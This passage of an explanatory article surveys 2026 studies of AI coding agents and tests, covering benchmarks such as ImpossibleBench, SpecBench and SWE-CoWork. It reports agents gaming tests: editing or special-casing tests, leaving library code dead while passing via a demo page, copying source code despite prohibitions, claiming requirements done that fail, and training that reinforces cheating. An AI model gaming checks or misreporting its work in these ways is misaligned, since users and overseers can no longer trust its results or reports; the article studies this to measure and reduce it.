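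These rates depend heavily on what the researchers chose to delete. One shortened description asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case but left out the requirement to return the text backwards if it contained no letters, which no programmer would guess. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that one person's judgement defined the intent behind each problem and that the rate is not an absolute measure. It doesn't show that models misread half of all real requests.

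Sonnet 4.6 produced at least one solution that passed the visible test on 47 problems. On 45 of them, either all of the passing solutions violated the intent or none did, so asking the same model for another solution would rarely have helped. The models met an unstated requirement when the most common way of writing the code happened to satisfy it. They always returned prime factors in ascending order, because the usual method of factorising a number produces them that way, but they never sorted lists of unique values.

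The solutions in *DevIntent* pass a valid test without cheating. Their failure therefore differs from the one studied by benchmarks such as ImpossibleBench, which give a model tests that contradict the specification to see whether it will game them. The fault in the *DevIntent* solutions lies in what Krentsel and colleagues call the requirement gap.

### Requirements the agent could have asked about

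*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated software company where they can ask 26 colleagues about missing requirements, as a real developer could. The benchmark contains 101 assignments, each from a different real project. Each assignment begins with a short handover, and the agent has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and workplace records, settle any contradictions, and write the code. Private tests then check the result.

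The assignments are much larger than the repairs in SWE-bench. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press article on the benchmark, reports that the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two best of eleven models, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. But GPT-6 Astra completed only eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 only seven, because an assignment counts as complete only when all its tests pass.

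Missing information explains part of the shortfall. When colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to wait for an answer, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases, and it ended up with 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Xuan also gave two models the complete requirements at the start, which raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points but did not change the number of completed assignments. Cornelißen adds that, among Opus 5.5's failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, 56% concerned a requirement the agent already knew about.

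The benchmark also compares the agent's account of its work with the result. Of the 826 requirements Opus 5.5 reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. This figure indicates how far to trust the agent's claims that work is finished, which are all that many users read. It is not the rate of wrong patches among those that passed a visible suite. The detailed analysis covers one model, and the colleagues were played by a language model, which may answer differently from people.

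### When the tests reject correct code

The 31% figure also depends on the private tests requiring only what the agent could have found out, which isn't always true of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gave flawed tests as one reason for dropping the benchmark, along with signs that models had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects.

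Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the company estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents examined these in depth, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers checked each task and found 249 broken.

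OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. The shipping rule can illustrate each of them:

| Flaw | Example with the shipping rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A test calls a helper function by a name the issue never mentions | Rejects correct code |
| Underspecified prompt | The issue leaves out the €50 threshold, but a hidden test checks it | Rejects code that does all the issue asks |
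| Low-coverage tests | No test uses a coupon | Accepts wrong code |
| Misleading prompt | The issue says "before discounts", but the tests expect "after discounts" | Rejects code that follows the issue |

The engineers named low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%, so most of the broken tasks had some other main flaw. The real number of lax tests could well be higher, because the filter relied partly on how models failed, and a test that accepts wrong code produces no failure to examine. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since overly strict tests lower its own models' scores.

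The flaws can matter even when scores are high. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Those passes could come from lax tests, lucky guesses or solutions memorized in training, and the score does not show which.

Overly strict and overly lax tests have a common origin. A developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that particular fix, with the finished patch in view. Suppose one of the shop's programmers corrects the coupon error by moving the discount into a new function, `discounted_price`, and adds two tests:

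```python
def test_discounted_price():
    assert discounted_price(60, 20) == 48

def test_coupon_can_cost_free_shipping():
    assert total(60, 20) == 53
```

These tests are sensible for the programmer's own patch, but the first is too strict for judging anyone else's. An agent that corrects the calculation inside `total` follows the shop's rule exactly, but fails that test because `discounted_price` does not exist.

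The second test is too lax. Consider a patch that charges shipping on every order with a coupon:

```python
shipping = 0 if goods >= 50 and coupon == 0 else 5
```

The bill for €60 of goods with a 20% coupon is now €53, as the test requires, and both tests that originally passed still pass. But €100 of goods with the same coupon costs €85 instead of €80. The programmer had no reason to test for this mistake, because the correct fix could not cause it.

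In normal work, the programmer who wrote the tests or a reviewer would notice either problem and talk to the author of the patch. A benchmark keeps the tests but not such conversations. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests often come out of long discussions, and that the description, code and tests don't always match afterwards.

Adding stricter tests therefore does not fully solve the problem of lax ones. Where the specification leaves a detail open, as it did with the Matplotlib canvas, testing that detail can reject a legitimate solution, while leaving it untested can let through something the users did not want. Somebody first has to decide what the code should do. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks benchmark publishers to at least make such decisions visible by listing the hidden requirements their tests assume and reporting a second score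 on any cleaner subset of tasks.

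## What agents do when passing the tests becomes the goal

SWE-bench hides its grading tests from the agent, but in everyday programming an agent can usually run the tests any number of times. The agent then uses the tests to guide its work, and the programmer uses the same tests as evidence that the code is right. The more closely the agent fits its code to the tests, the weaker that evidence is for behaviour the tests don't cover.

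### How repeated attempts favour code that fits the tests

Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 5% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the visible tests, and a 90% chance of failing them. With one attempt, the programmer has a 5% chance of receiving wrong code that passes. If the agent can try up to 20 times and stops at the first pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Half of those passes are wrong, so the chance of receiving wrong code that passes rises to about 44%. The tests have not changed, but retrying has replaced most of the visible failures with a mixture of correct code and code with hidden faults.

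Real attempts are not independent, which can make the problem worse. A failure message usually shows the input and the expected output, so the agent aims its next edit at that case. If the shop's failing test covers one order with a coupon, the suite will pass with either the correct fix or a wrong one that charges shipping on every order with a coupon. If the agent writes the wrong fix, no failing test remains to prompt a correction.

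Some systems make this selection explicit by generating many versions of a program and building on those with the best test scores. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's agent Codex inside such a system and asked for a C compiler. One version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The system instead selected a version that only stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the held-out tests.

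Searching for longer doesn't reliably help. In an earlier study by the same team, printed as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors in 43 tasks. They could measure each program's speed on its own, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with an improvement on the visible measure was higher than the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

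### How training can strengthen the habit

Developers also use tests to train the models behind coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. If wrong code passes, training reinforces it too.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of attempts by one of Alibaba's Qwen models at its training tasks. The review flagged 30% of the attempts for overfitting to visible tests. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, perhaps because the model overfitted more often on harder tasks. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but these passed 72.3% of the time, so a reward for passing would tend to encourage retrieval.

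The team then filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and began monitoring how the agent passed the tests. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by flagged shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

A smaller experiment isolates one way the habit can start. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can change both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the model has solved the original puzzle.

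Khalifa and colleagues first collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This is a common way to prepare training data, but some answers passed because o4-mini had cheated when it could not find a solution. These made up about 1.2% of the data, fewer than 200 examples.

Eight small models then went through reinforcement learning. Without the o4-mini examples, only two learned to cheat. Several others learned to cheat when they were trained on the examples first, and one of them cheated on 96% of the puzzles. Another model of similar size still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples beforehand, the worst-affected model almost never cheated and solved more puzzles than with any other remedy they tried.

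The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. An automated monitor checked one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, and judged that 3% exploited the tests before training and 38% did afterwards. The shortcuts differed from those in the puzzle, so the model had apparently learned something more general than a single trick. All of these models were far smaller than the ones in commercial coding agents, so the experiment shows how training can create the habit, but doesn't measure how often that has happened in practice.

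### Misreading, inability and reward hacking

When code passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies:

| Explanation | How it could produce a wrong shipping function | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | The agent takes the €50 threshold to mean the price before discounts and implements that rule | A clearer specification, or a test that states the intended rule |
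| Inability | The agent understands the rule but cannot make it work with every kind of discount | A more capable agent or a smaller task |
| Reward hacking | The agent fits the code to the orders in the tests, whatever the rule requires | Tests it cannot exploit, stricter instructions, or a way to stop without passing |

The finished function may not show whether the agent gamed the tests or made a simple mistake. Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. In their puzzle, a model could pass with a wrong answer only by tampering with a file, so a wrong answer that passed always meant cheating. But an ordinary program can contain a simple mistake that the visible tests don't catch.

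Khalifa and colleagues give examples of both reward hacking and ordinary bugs. In one, a model had to find the largest number below n that divides n evenly. It returned 1 every time, which satisfied both visible tests, and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. They count this as reward hacking. In another, a model had to add up periods of time that might overlap. It wrote a general method that handled overlaps incorrectly, and none of the visible tests contained an overlap. They count this as an ordinary bug.

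*TestJack* (2026), which describes a system for auditing coding benchmarks, has a sensible rule for unclear cases. Auditors should prefer the weaker label, "overfit or incomplete", unless the agent stated its intention or the code contains clear structural evidence, such as values copied from the tests. Values that also appear in the tests are not suspicious if the specification requires them. For example, the shipping function contains the numbers 50 and 5 because they are in the shop's rule.

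Experiments that change one condition at a time can provide better evidence. If the wrong code disappears when the agent receives a clearer request, the agent probably misread the original. If the wrong code appears only when the agent can run the tests, fitting to the tests is a more likely explanation.

### A finished table and an unused library

Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) varied access to the tests in this way in *Building to the Test*. They asked agents to take an interactive data table written in React, a framework for building web pages, and rebuild it in Angular, a different framework. The agents had the original source code, so they could look up any detail of the table's behaviour. They had to deliver a reusable library, a package of components that other programs can use, and the instructions explicitly ruled out a one-piece demonstration.

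The researchers used 222 hidden tests that operated the table in a browser. A browser cannot display a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library's components. Agents with access to the tests could run them as often as they liked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each attempted the task nine times. In three runs, each agent had no access to the tests. In another three, it had access and a warning to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, the researchers removed the warning and some of the working guidance, and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

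Ma and colleagues then checked four features of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. They called a feature dead if it existed in the library but the demonstration page used its own copy of the code, and missing if the library had no working implementation of it.

| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Dead or missing parts in each run (of 4) |
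|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The agents that could not run the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries. When agents had access to the tests, eleven of the twelve runs scored at least 221, but seven of those eleven had dead or missing parts. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines. In the remaining run, which scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a real library much like those from the runs without access.

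A dead component is easy to overlook because its code looks complete. To confirm that the demonstration page wasn't using it, the researchers disabled the relevant method in the library and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run with a working library, the same change reduced passes from 29 to 17.

Disabling each of the twelve dead parts changed nothing. The researchers also disabled three parts that the demonstration pages did use, and each time some tests failed. A programmer can use the same check on other code, for example by disabling the shipping function that the shop's website and invoicing program are supposed to share. If the website's tests still pass, the website is calculating shipping somewhere else.

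The agents that produced the dead libraries probably didn't misread the instructions. The instructions were clear, and agents that hadn't run the tests followed them. The dead parts also show that the agents had written library code before bypassing it. During one GPT-5.5 run that left three parts missing, the agent said its plan was to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the software that runs the tests).

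Inability is harder to rule out, at least for GPT-5.5. Claude passed all 222 tests with a fully working library four times, so it was capable of the task. GPT-5.5 never passed more than 173 with such a library. It may have been unable to reach a near-perfect score through the library, or it may have found the demonstration page an easier place to put the code. Ma and colleagues see evidence of failures of both integrity and competence.

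They also avoid the term reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. But a perfect score with a dead library does fit the wider sense of the term, which is scoring well without doing what the score stands for. The tests checked how the table behaved but not where the code belonged, which was also part of the request.

The study covers one task, with three runs for each combination of agent and condition, so it can't establish how common the problem is. The scores for agents without test access are also slightly uncertain. These agents delivered no demonstration page, so the researchers wrote one for each library, and they estimate that the remaining errors affect one to eight tests per run.

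### Single features and their combinations

*SpecBench* covers a wider range of work, with 30 tasks that vary from a small parser for a data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests check combinations of the same features. Zhao and colleagues define a "reward hacking gap":

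**gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed**

One agent-written database, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables or group results, but when a query did both, the grouping code could not find the columns from the join.

The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. The paper's abstract gives the growth as 28 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, while the main text gives it as 27 points at the 90th percentile. The figure therefore describes how the worst runs change with size, rather than the typical run. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

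Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap measures reward hacking because the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification requires every combination those tests check, and a reference program passes both suites, so an agent that followed the specification would pass both.

This argument shows that the code is wrong, but not why. The faulty shipping function, for example, can pass separate tests of the threshold and of coupons and fail only when the two are combined. Its gap could therefore be as large as 100 points even if the agent had simply misread the rule.

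Several of the benchmark's results suggest that inability explains much of the gap. Weaker models passed almost as many visible tests as stronger ones but far fewer held-out tests. Manual inspection found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure was the one in the database example, where each feature works only in isolation. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate reward hacking.

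The researchers also added tests of feature combinations to the visible suite. This should have closed the gap if agents were failing only because nothing had prompted them to make the features work together. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of the combinations.

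The clearest counterexample is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers did not use *SpecBench*, so nobody could have fitted the program to the benchmark's visible tests. It still had a 14.5-point gap, almost entirely because it accepted invalid C programs. The developers had relied on a well-known suite that checks only whether valid programs work.

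The gap is better understood as a measure of how far the visible score overstates the quality of the code, whatever the cause. It needs to be read alongside the scores, because a program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero. Some of the broken compilers in the study had a gap of zero for this reason.

### Agents commissioned to build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents create, extend or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that repairs software. A few examples cannot come close to covering what these tasks request. Each of the 20 tasks that involve creating or extending an agent comes with written requirements and two visible cases. Six held-out cases then test the finished agent, including on requirements that the visible cases leave out. Automated checks give zero to a finished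 agent that does not run, and a language model scores the rest from 0 to 100.

In eleven of the 50 attempts to create a new agent, the last score on the visible cases was at least 90, but the held-out scores for those eleven averaged 9.9. Across all tasks, the best coding agents averaged 19.1 for creating agents and 31.6 for extending existing ones.

There is evidence of both overfitting and inability. Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 13 of the 33 attempts that delivered an extension. They found the same problem in 14 of the 25 attempts at another five tasks, which asked for improvements to a working agent. In one of these, the coding agent wrote separate instructions for each kind of task it had seen and used keywords to choose between them. The resulting agent scored 59.4 points higher than the original on the visible cases but 15.1 points lower on the held-out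 ones.

But many of the products had more basic problems. Of 270 held-out runs of newly created agents, 157 failed the automated checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. An agent that crashes on new input may have been fitted to the old input or may simply be badly built. In eight of one model's ten attempts at extending an agent, feedback during development named a violated requirement, but the model failed to fix the violation in the finished product.

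Withholding the visible cases would not solve the problem. In a small side experiment on two tasks, agents with no visible cases scored an average of 0 on one task and 4.2 on the other. With two cases, they averaged 34.3 and 33.5. Scores did not improve further with four cases, although there were only three attempts per condition and the results varied widely.

### Tests that contradict the specification

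*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) largely rules out inability as an explanation by altering tests so that no correct program can pass them. One version changes a single expected value, as if a test for the shop expected €48 where the rule gives €53. The other adds a contradictory assertion, as if the tests expected the same order to cost both €53 and €48.

An agent that follows the specification will normally fail a test that contradicts it, and so will an agent that is merely incompetent. The researchers told the agents to give the specification priority, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. They counted every pass as cheating, so the ideal score was zero.

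On 349 altered SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. With contradictory assertions, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on short contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one changed value.

Some agents changed the tests despite the instructions. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that handled them as special cases. When the tests contained contradictory assertions, the Claude models mostly changed them, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

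Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly using the contradictory version:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording instead of the loosest, on contest problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% | No significant change on the original problems |
| Strict wording instead of a looser one, on SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% | Not reported |
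| Hiding the tests | Close to zero | Agents solve fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Lower, especially for Opus 4.1 | Ordinary performance recovers, but other shortcuts still work |
| One submission instead of several, average of all models | 38% to 33% | Success on ordinary tasks falls from 83% to 80% |
| Allowing the agent to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; little change for Opus 4.1 | Small loss on ordinary tasks |

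The prompt's wording matters partly because it makes clear what the person wants. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that chose the tests was still obeying half of the request. But the next prompt dropped the request to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the contest problems. Banning edits to the tests was not enough. The most effective prompt told the model to stop, identify the flawed tests and explain what was wrong with them.

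The option to stop probably works for a similar reason. Without it, the agent keeps receiving reports of failure and has no acceptable way to finish. But agents cheated more often on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so they did not cheat only when the programming was too hard for them. Perhaps this is because an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut.

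Contradictory tests are unusual in everyday work, but tests with a wrong expected value are not. An agent given such a test may write incorrect code to pass it. Telling the agent that it may question the test takes little effort and, for some models, makes this much less likely.

### Results for models released in 2026

An agent can only question a test if it notices the problem. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a check that looks for conflicts between the specification and the tests before an agent starts work. On 349 SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, the check found 57.0% of the conflicts with GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.5% with Claude Opus 5. Most of the remaining results were inconclusive. On the unaltered tasks, it raised false alarms in 6.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% with Claude Opus 5.

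Agents can also cheat without exploiting the tests. *ProgramBench* (2026) measures whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the three stronger models had internet access, a panel of language-model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks, even though the instructions prohibited it. In most of these cases, the model had looked up the original source code. The resulting code may be correct, so hidden tests would not reveal the cheating.

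*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on SWE-bench Pro and reports how many it classed as violations, a kind of unearned pass:

| Model | Tasks with passes examined | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

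The rate does not rise or fall steadily from older to newer models. It rose sharply with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell just as sharply with their successors. Fable 5.1 also passed 36 of 70 tasks, down from 52 for Fable 5, as one would expect if many of the earlier passes were unearned.

The figures do not apply to SWE-bench Pro as a whole. The Anthropic and OpenAI models attempted different numbers of tasks, and GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed every task they attempted, which suggests that the tasks were not a random sample. The number of violations also depends on how much opportunity a benchmark gives models to commit them. On MCP Atlas, another benchmark in the same audit, Fable 5 had no violations in 295 passes.

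## Tests copied from the code they check

Agents write tests as well as code, often after the code is finished. Suppose a programmer notices that no test of the shipping function uses a coupon and asks the agent to add one. The agent might then proceed as follows:

1. It reads `total` to see what the function does with a coupon.
2. It picks an input, such as goods of €60 with a 20% coupon.
3. It works out what the function returns, either by following the code line by line or by running it. Both give €48.
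4. It writes that result into an assertion: `assert total(60, 20) == 48`.
5. It runs the test. If the test passes, the agent keeps it. If the test fails, the agent changes the expected value or deletes the test.

The fifth step can produce the same result even when the agent starts from the shop's rule. Suppose it correctly writes a test that expects €53. The test fails with a message that the function returned €48. The message does not show whether the test or the function is wrong, and an agent that assumes the code is correct will change the 53 to 48.

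The suite's new coupon test passes, but it contains the same mistake as the code it was supposed to check, because the agent copied the expected output from that code.

Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, describes a faulty function for checking whether a credit card has expired. A card is valid until the end of the month printed on it, but the function treated it as expired from the second day of that month. An AI tool wrote a test that set the date to 16 September 2026 and checked that a card marked 09/26 had expired, and the test passed.

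### Four possible outcomes

To find out whether a test repeats a fault, one has to run it on both the faulty code and a corrected version. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, name the four possible outcomes. Here they are for the shipping function:

| Test | On the wrong function | On the right function | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
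| €60 of goods, 20% coupon, expects €53 | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| €60 of goods, 20% coupon, expects €48 | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| €100 of goods, 20% coupon, expects €80 | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| €60 of goods, 20% coupon, expects €65 | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The invalid test adds shipping but omits the discount. The weak test is weak only for this fault, and it would catch a function that never applied coupons.

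A programmer checking new code has only one version of it, and so can see only the first column of results. Fault-revealing and invalid tests both fail there, while fault-enforcing and weak tests both pass. A tool that keeps only passing tests therefore discards every test that reveals the fault, however good the model is at writing tests.

The rule makes sense for tests whose purpose is to detect later changes. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, call these "hardening" tests and contrast them with "catching" tests, which are meant to fail on a faulty change before it enters the main code. The Meta team reported 41 failures of generated catching tests to the engineers responsible for the changes, who confirmed eight as bugs, four of them serious. Most of the failures were false alarms, which helps explain why tools discard failing tests,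 but the engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

### Faults planted in 145 pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests enforce faults in three Python libraries: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They took 145 pull requests that the projects had merged and treated the merged code as correct. They then went through four steps:

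1. They planted small faults, as in mutation testing, in and around the functions that each pull request had changed. This gave 60,780 faulty versions.
2. They ran the project's own tests and discarded every version in which those tests detected the fault, because a developer would probably have noticed it before merging.
3. They gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the faulty code. If it never succeeded, they discarded the version, since the change might make no difference to the program's behaviour.
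4. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. The model had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed.

Ordinary tools would discard a test that still failed after the last turn. The researchers kept these tests to count how many revealed a fault.

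| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests classified | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. Keeping only the passing tests, as is usual, would have raised the fault-enforcing share to about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas, and removed every fault-revealing test.

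In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so the function raised an error when called with its default settings, and the generated test required that error. A person might have questioned why a function would reject its own defaults. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. Even excluding those tests, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 2.6 to 1 in each project.

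These percentages apply to code that already contains a fault the project's tests have missed, so they don't mean that 8–17% of all AI-written tests are wrong. They also vary widely between pull requests. The 95% interval for SciPy's fault-enforcing share is 8.4% to 26.2%.

### What happens when the code changes later

A test that enforces a fault can also make the fault harder to fix. If a programmer corrects the shipping function, the test that expects €48 fails, and the programmer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. An agent told to keep all the tests passing might undo the correction.

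To see how long such tests last, Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs, each a planted fault and a test that enforced it, through the project's later pull requests. They planted the same fault again in each later version of the code and reran the test. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their faults at the end. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that held the fault. The generated tests began to detect the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas, because new code crashed on it.

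The survival rate is high partly because nobody in the simulation reviewed the generated tests or looked for the faults. The developers' own tests give a better idea of what might happen in a real project. At least one of them later failed on the planted fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The researchers also let faults accumulate. Starting from one pull request, they moved through the later ones and added at most one fault at each, together with a test that enforced it. The longest simulated histories ended with 21 to 24 faults in the code. On average, 83–92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them at the end, and other faults almost never changed a test's result. The projects' own tests detected 14–30% of the faults individually, and at most 34–57% counting failures that the researchers could not trace to a single fault. The researchers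 describe the exercise as a deliberately adverse stress test, not a model of how faults build up in practice.

### From planted faults to real bugs

Planting a fault, such as a single changed operator, gives researchers a correct version for comparison, but the function names, comments and surrounding code usually still describe the correct behaviour. An agent that misread the shipping rule might also write a comment saying that the threshold applies before the coupon. Tests could therefore copy wrong behaviour from the code more often when an agent has misunderstood the request than when researchers have planted a fault.

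The fault-revealing share may also be too high. Charoosaei and colleagues kept only faults that a model could detect, and found that many of the fault-revealing tests caught obvious, unrealistic ones. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might notice more faults, but it might also be better at following the instruction to write a passing test.

There is some evidence from real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used the same 318 buggy Java methods and 11 models as in their study of coverage and mutation scores. The models wrote tests once from the buggy code and once from the corrected code:

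| Code the model saw | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected | 0.46% | 8.51% |

One buggy Java method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even when they were stored as different types of object. It returned "not equal" for "abc" stored as two different types, and a model wrote a test that required this answer.

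When the models saw the buggy code, fault-enforcing tests again outnumbered fault-revealing ones, but by a much smaller margin than in the study of planted faults. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller margin to the type of fault alone. In particular, Zhao and colleagues did not require the tests to pass.

In this experiment, the models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from the corrected code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from the buggy code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share. Perhaps the more capable models are better at following what the code does, whether or not it is right.

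Letting the models revise tests that failed to run did not solve the problem either. When they worked from the buggy code, three rounds of revision added an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests per model and only 18 fault-revealing ones.

### The effect of seeing the code

Zhao and colleagues also had the models describe each method's intended behaviour in prose, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. The average number of fault-revealing tests per model rose from 104 to 187, while fault-enforcing tests fell from 138 to 113. When the models saw both the description and the buggy code, they wrote only 122 fault-revealing tests and 146 fault-enforcing ones. The description helped mainly when it replaced the code. Some tests still enforced faults because the models had written the descriptions from the buggy code and sometimes included the bug.

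*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found a similar effect with small Python problems for which models had written faulty solutions. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone. Using a fresh session separates the tests from the code more strictly than telling a single agent to write its tests first.

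In other trials, when models could see the code, their fault detection rate was only about two percentage points lower without the task description than with it. The models seem to have taken expected values mostly from the code rather than the description.

The tests written with the code in view generally covered about as much of it as the others, and in many cases triggered the faulty behaviour more often. They detected fewer faults because their assertions expected the wrong results. Even the tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of the faults. Keeping the code out of view removes one source of error, but a model that misread the task when writing the code can misread it again when writing the tests.

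Test generators had this problem before today's agents did. Conventional ones, such as EvoSuite for Java, record what the current code does and use that as the expected result. Researchers later turned to language models, hoping the models could work out the intended behaviour instead. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed models a piece of code and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Given the whole surrounding class, GPT-4o mini recognised 60% of correct assertions when the code was right, but only 47% when the code contained a planted fault. Warning the model that the code might be buggy made little difference.

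Those models are now obsolete, but a revised version of the study repeats the test with GPT-5-mini, which recognised 92% of correct assertions when the code was right and 65% when it was faulty. GPT-5-mini did better than the older models in both conditions, but its accuracy fell more than theirs when the code was faulty.

### Recording current behaviour on purpose

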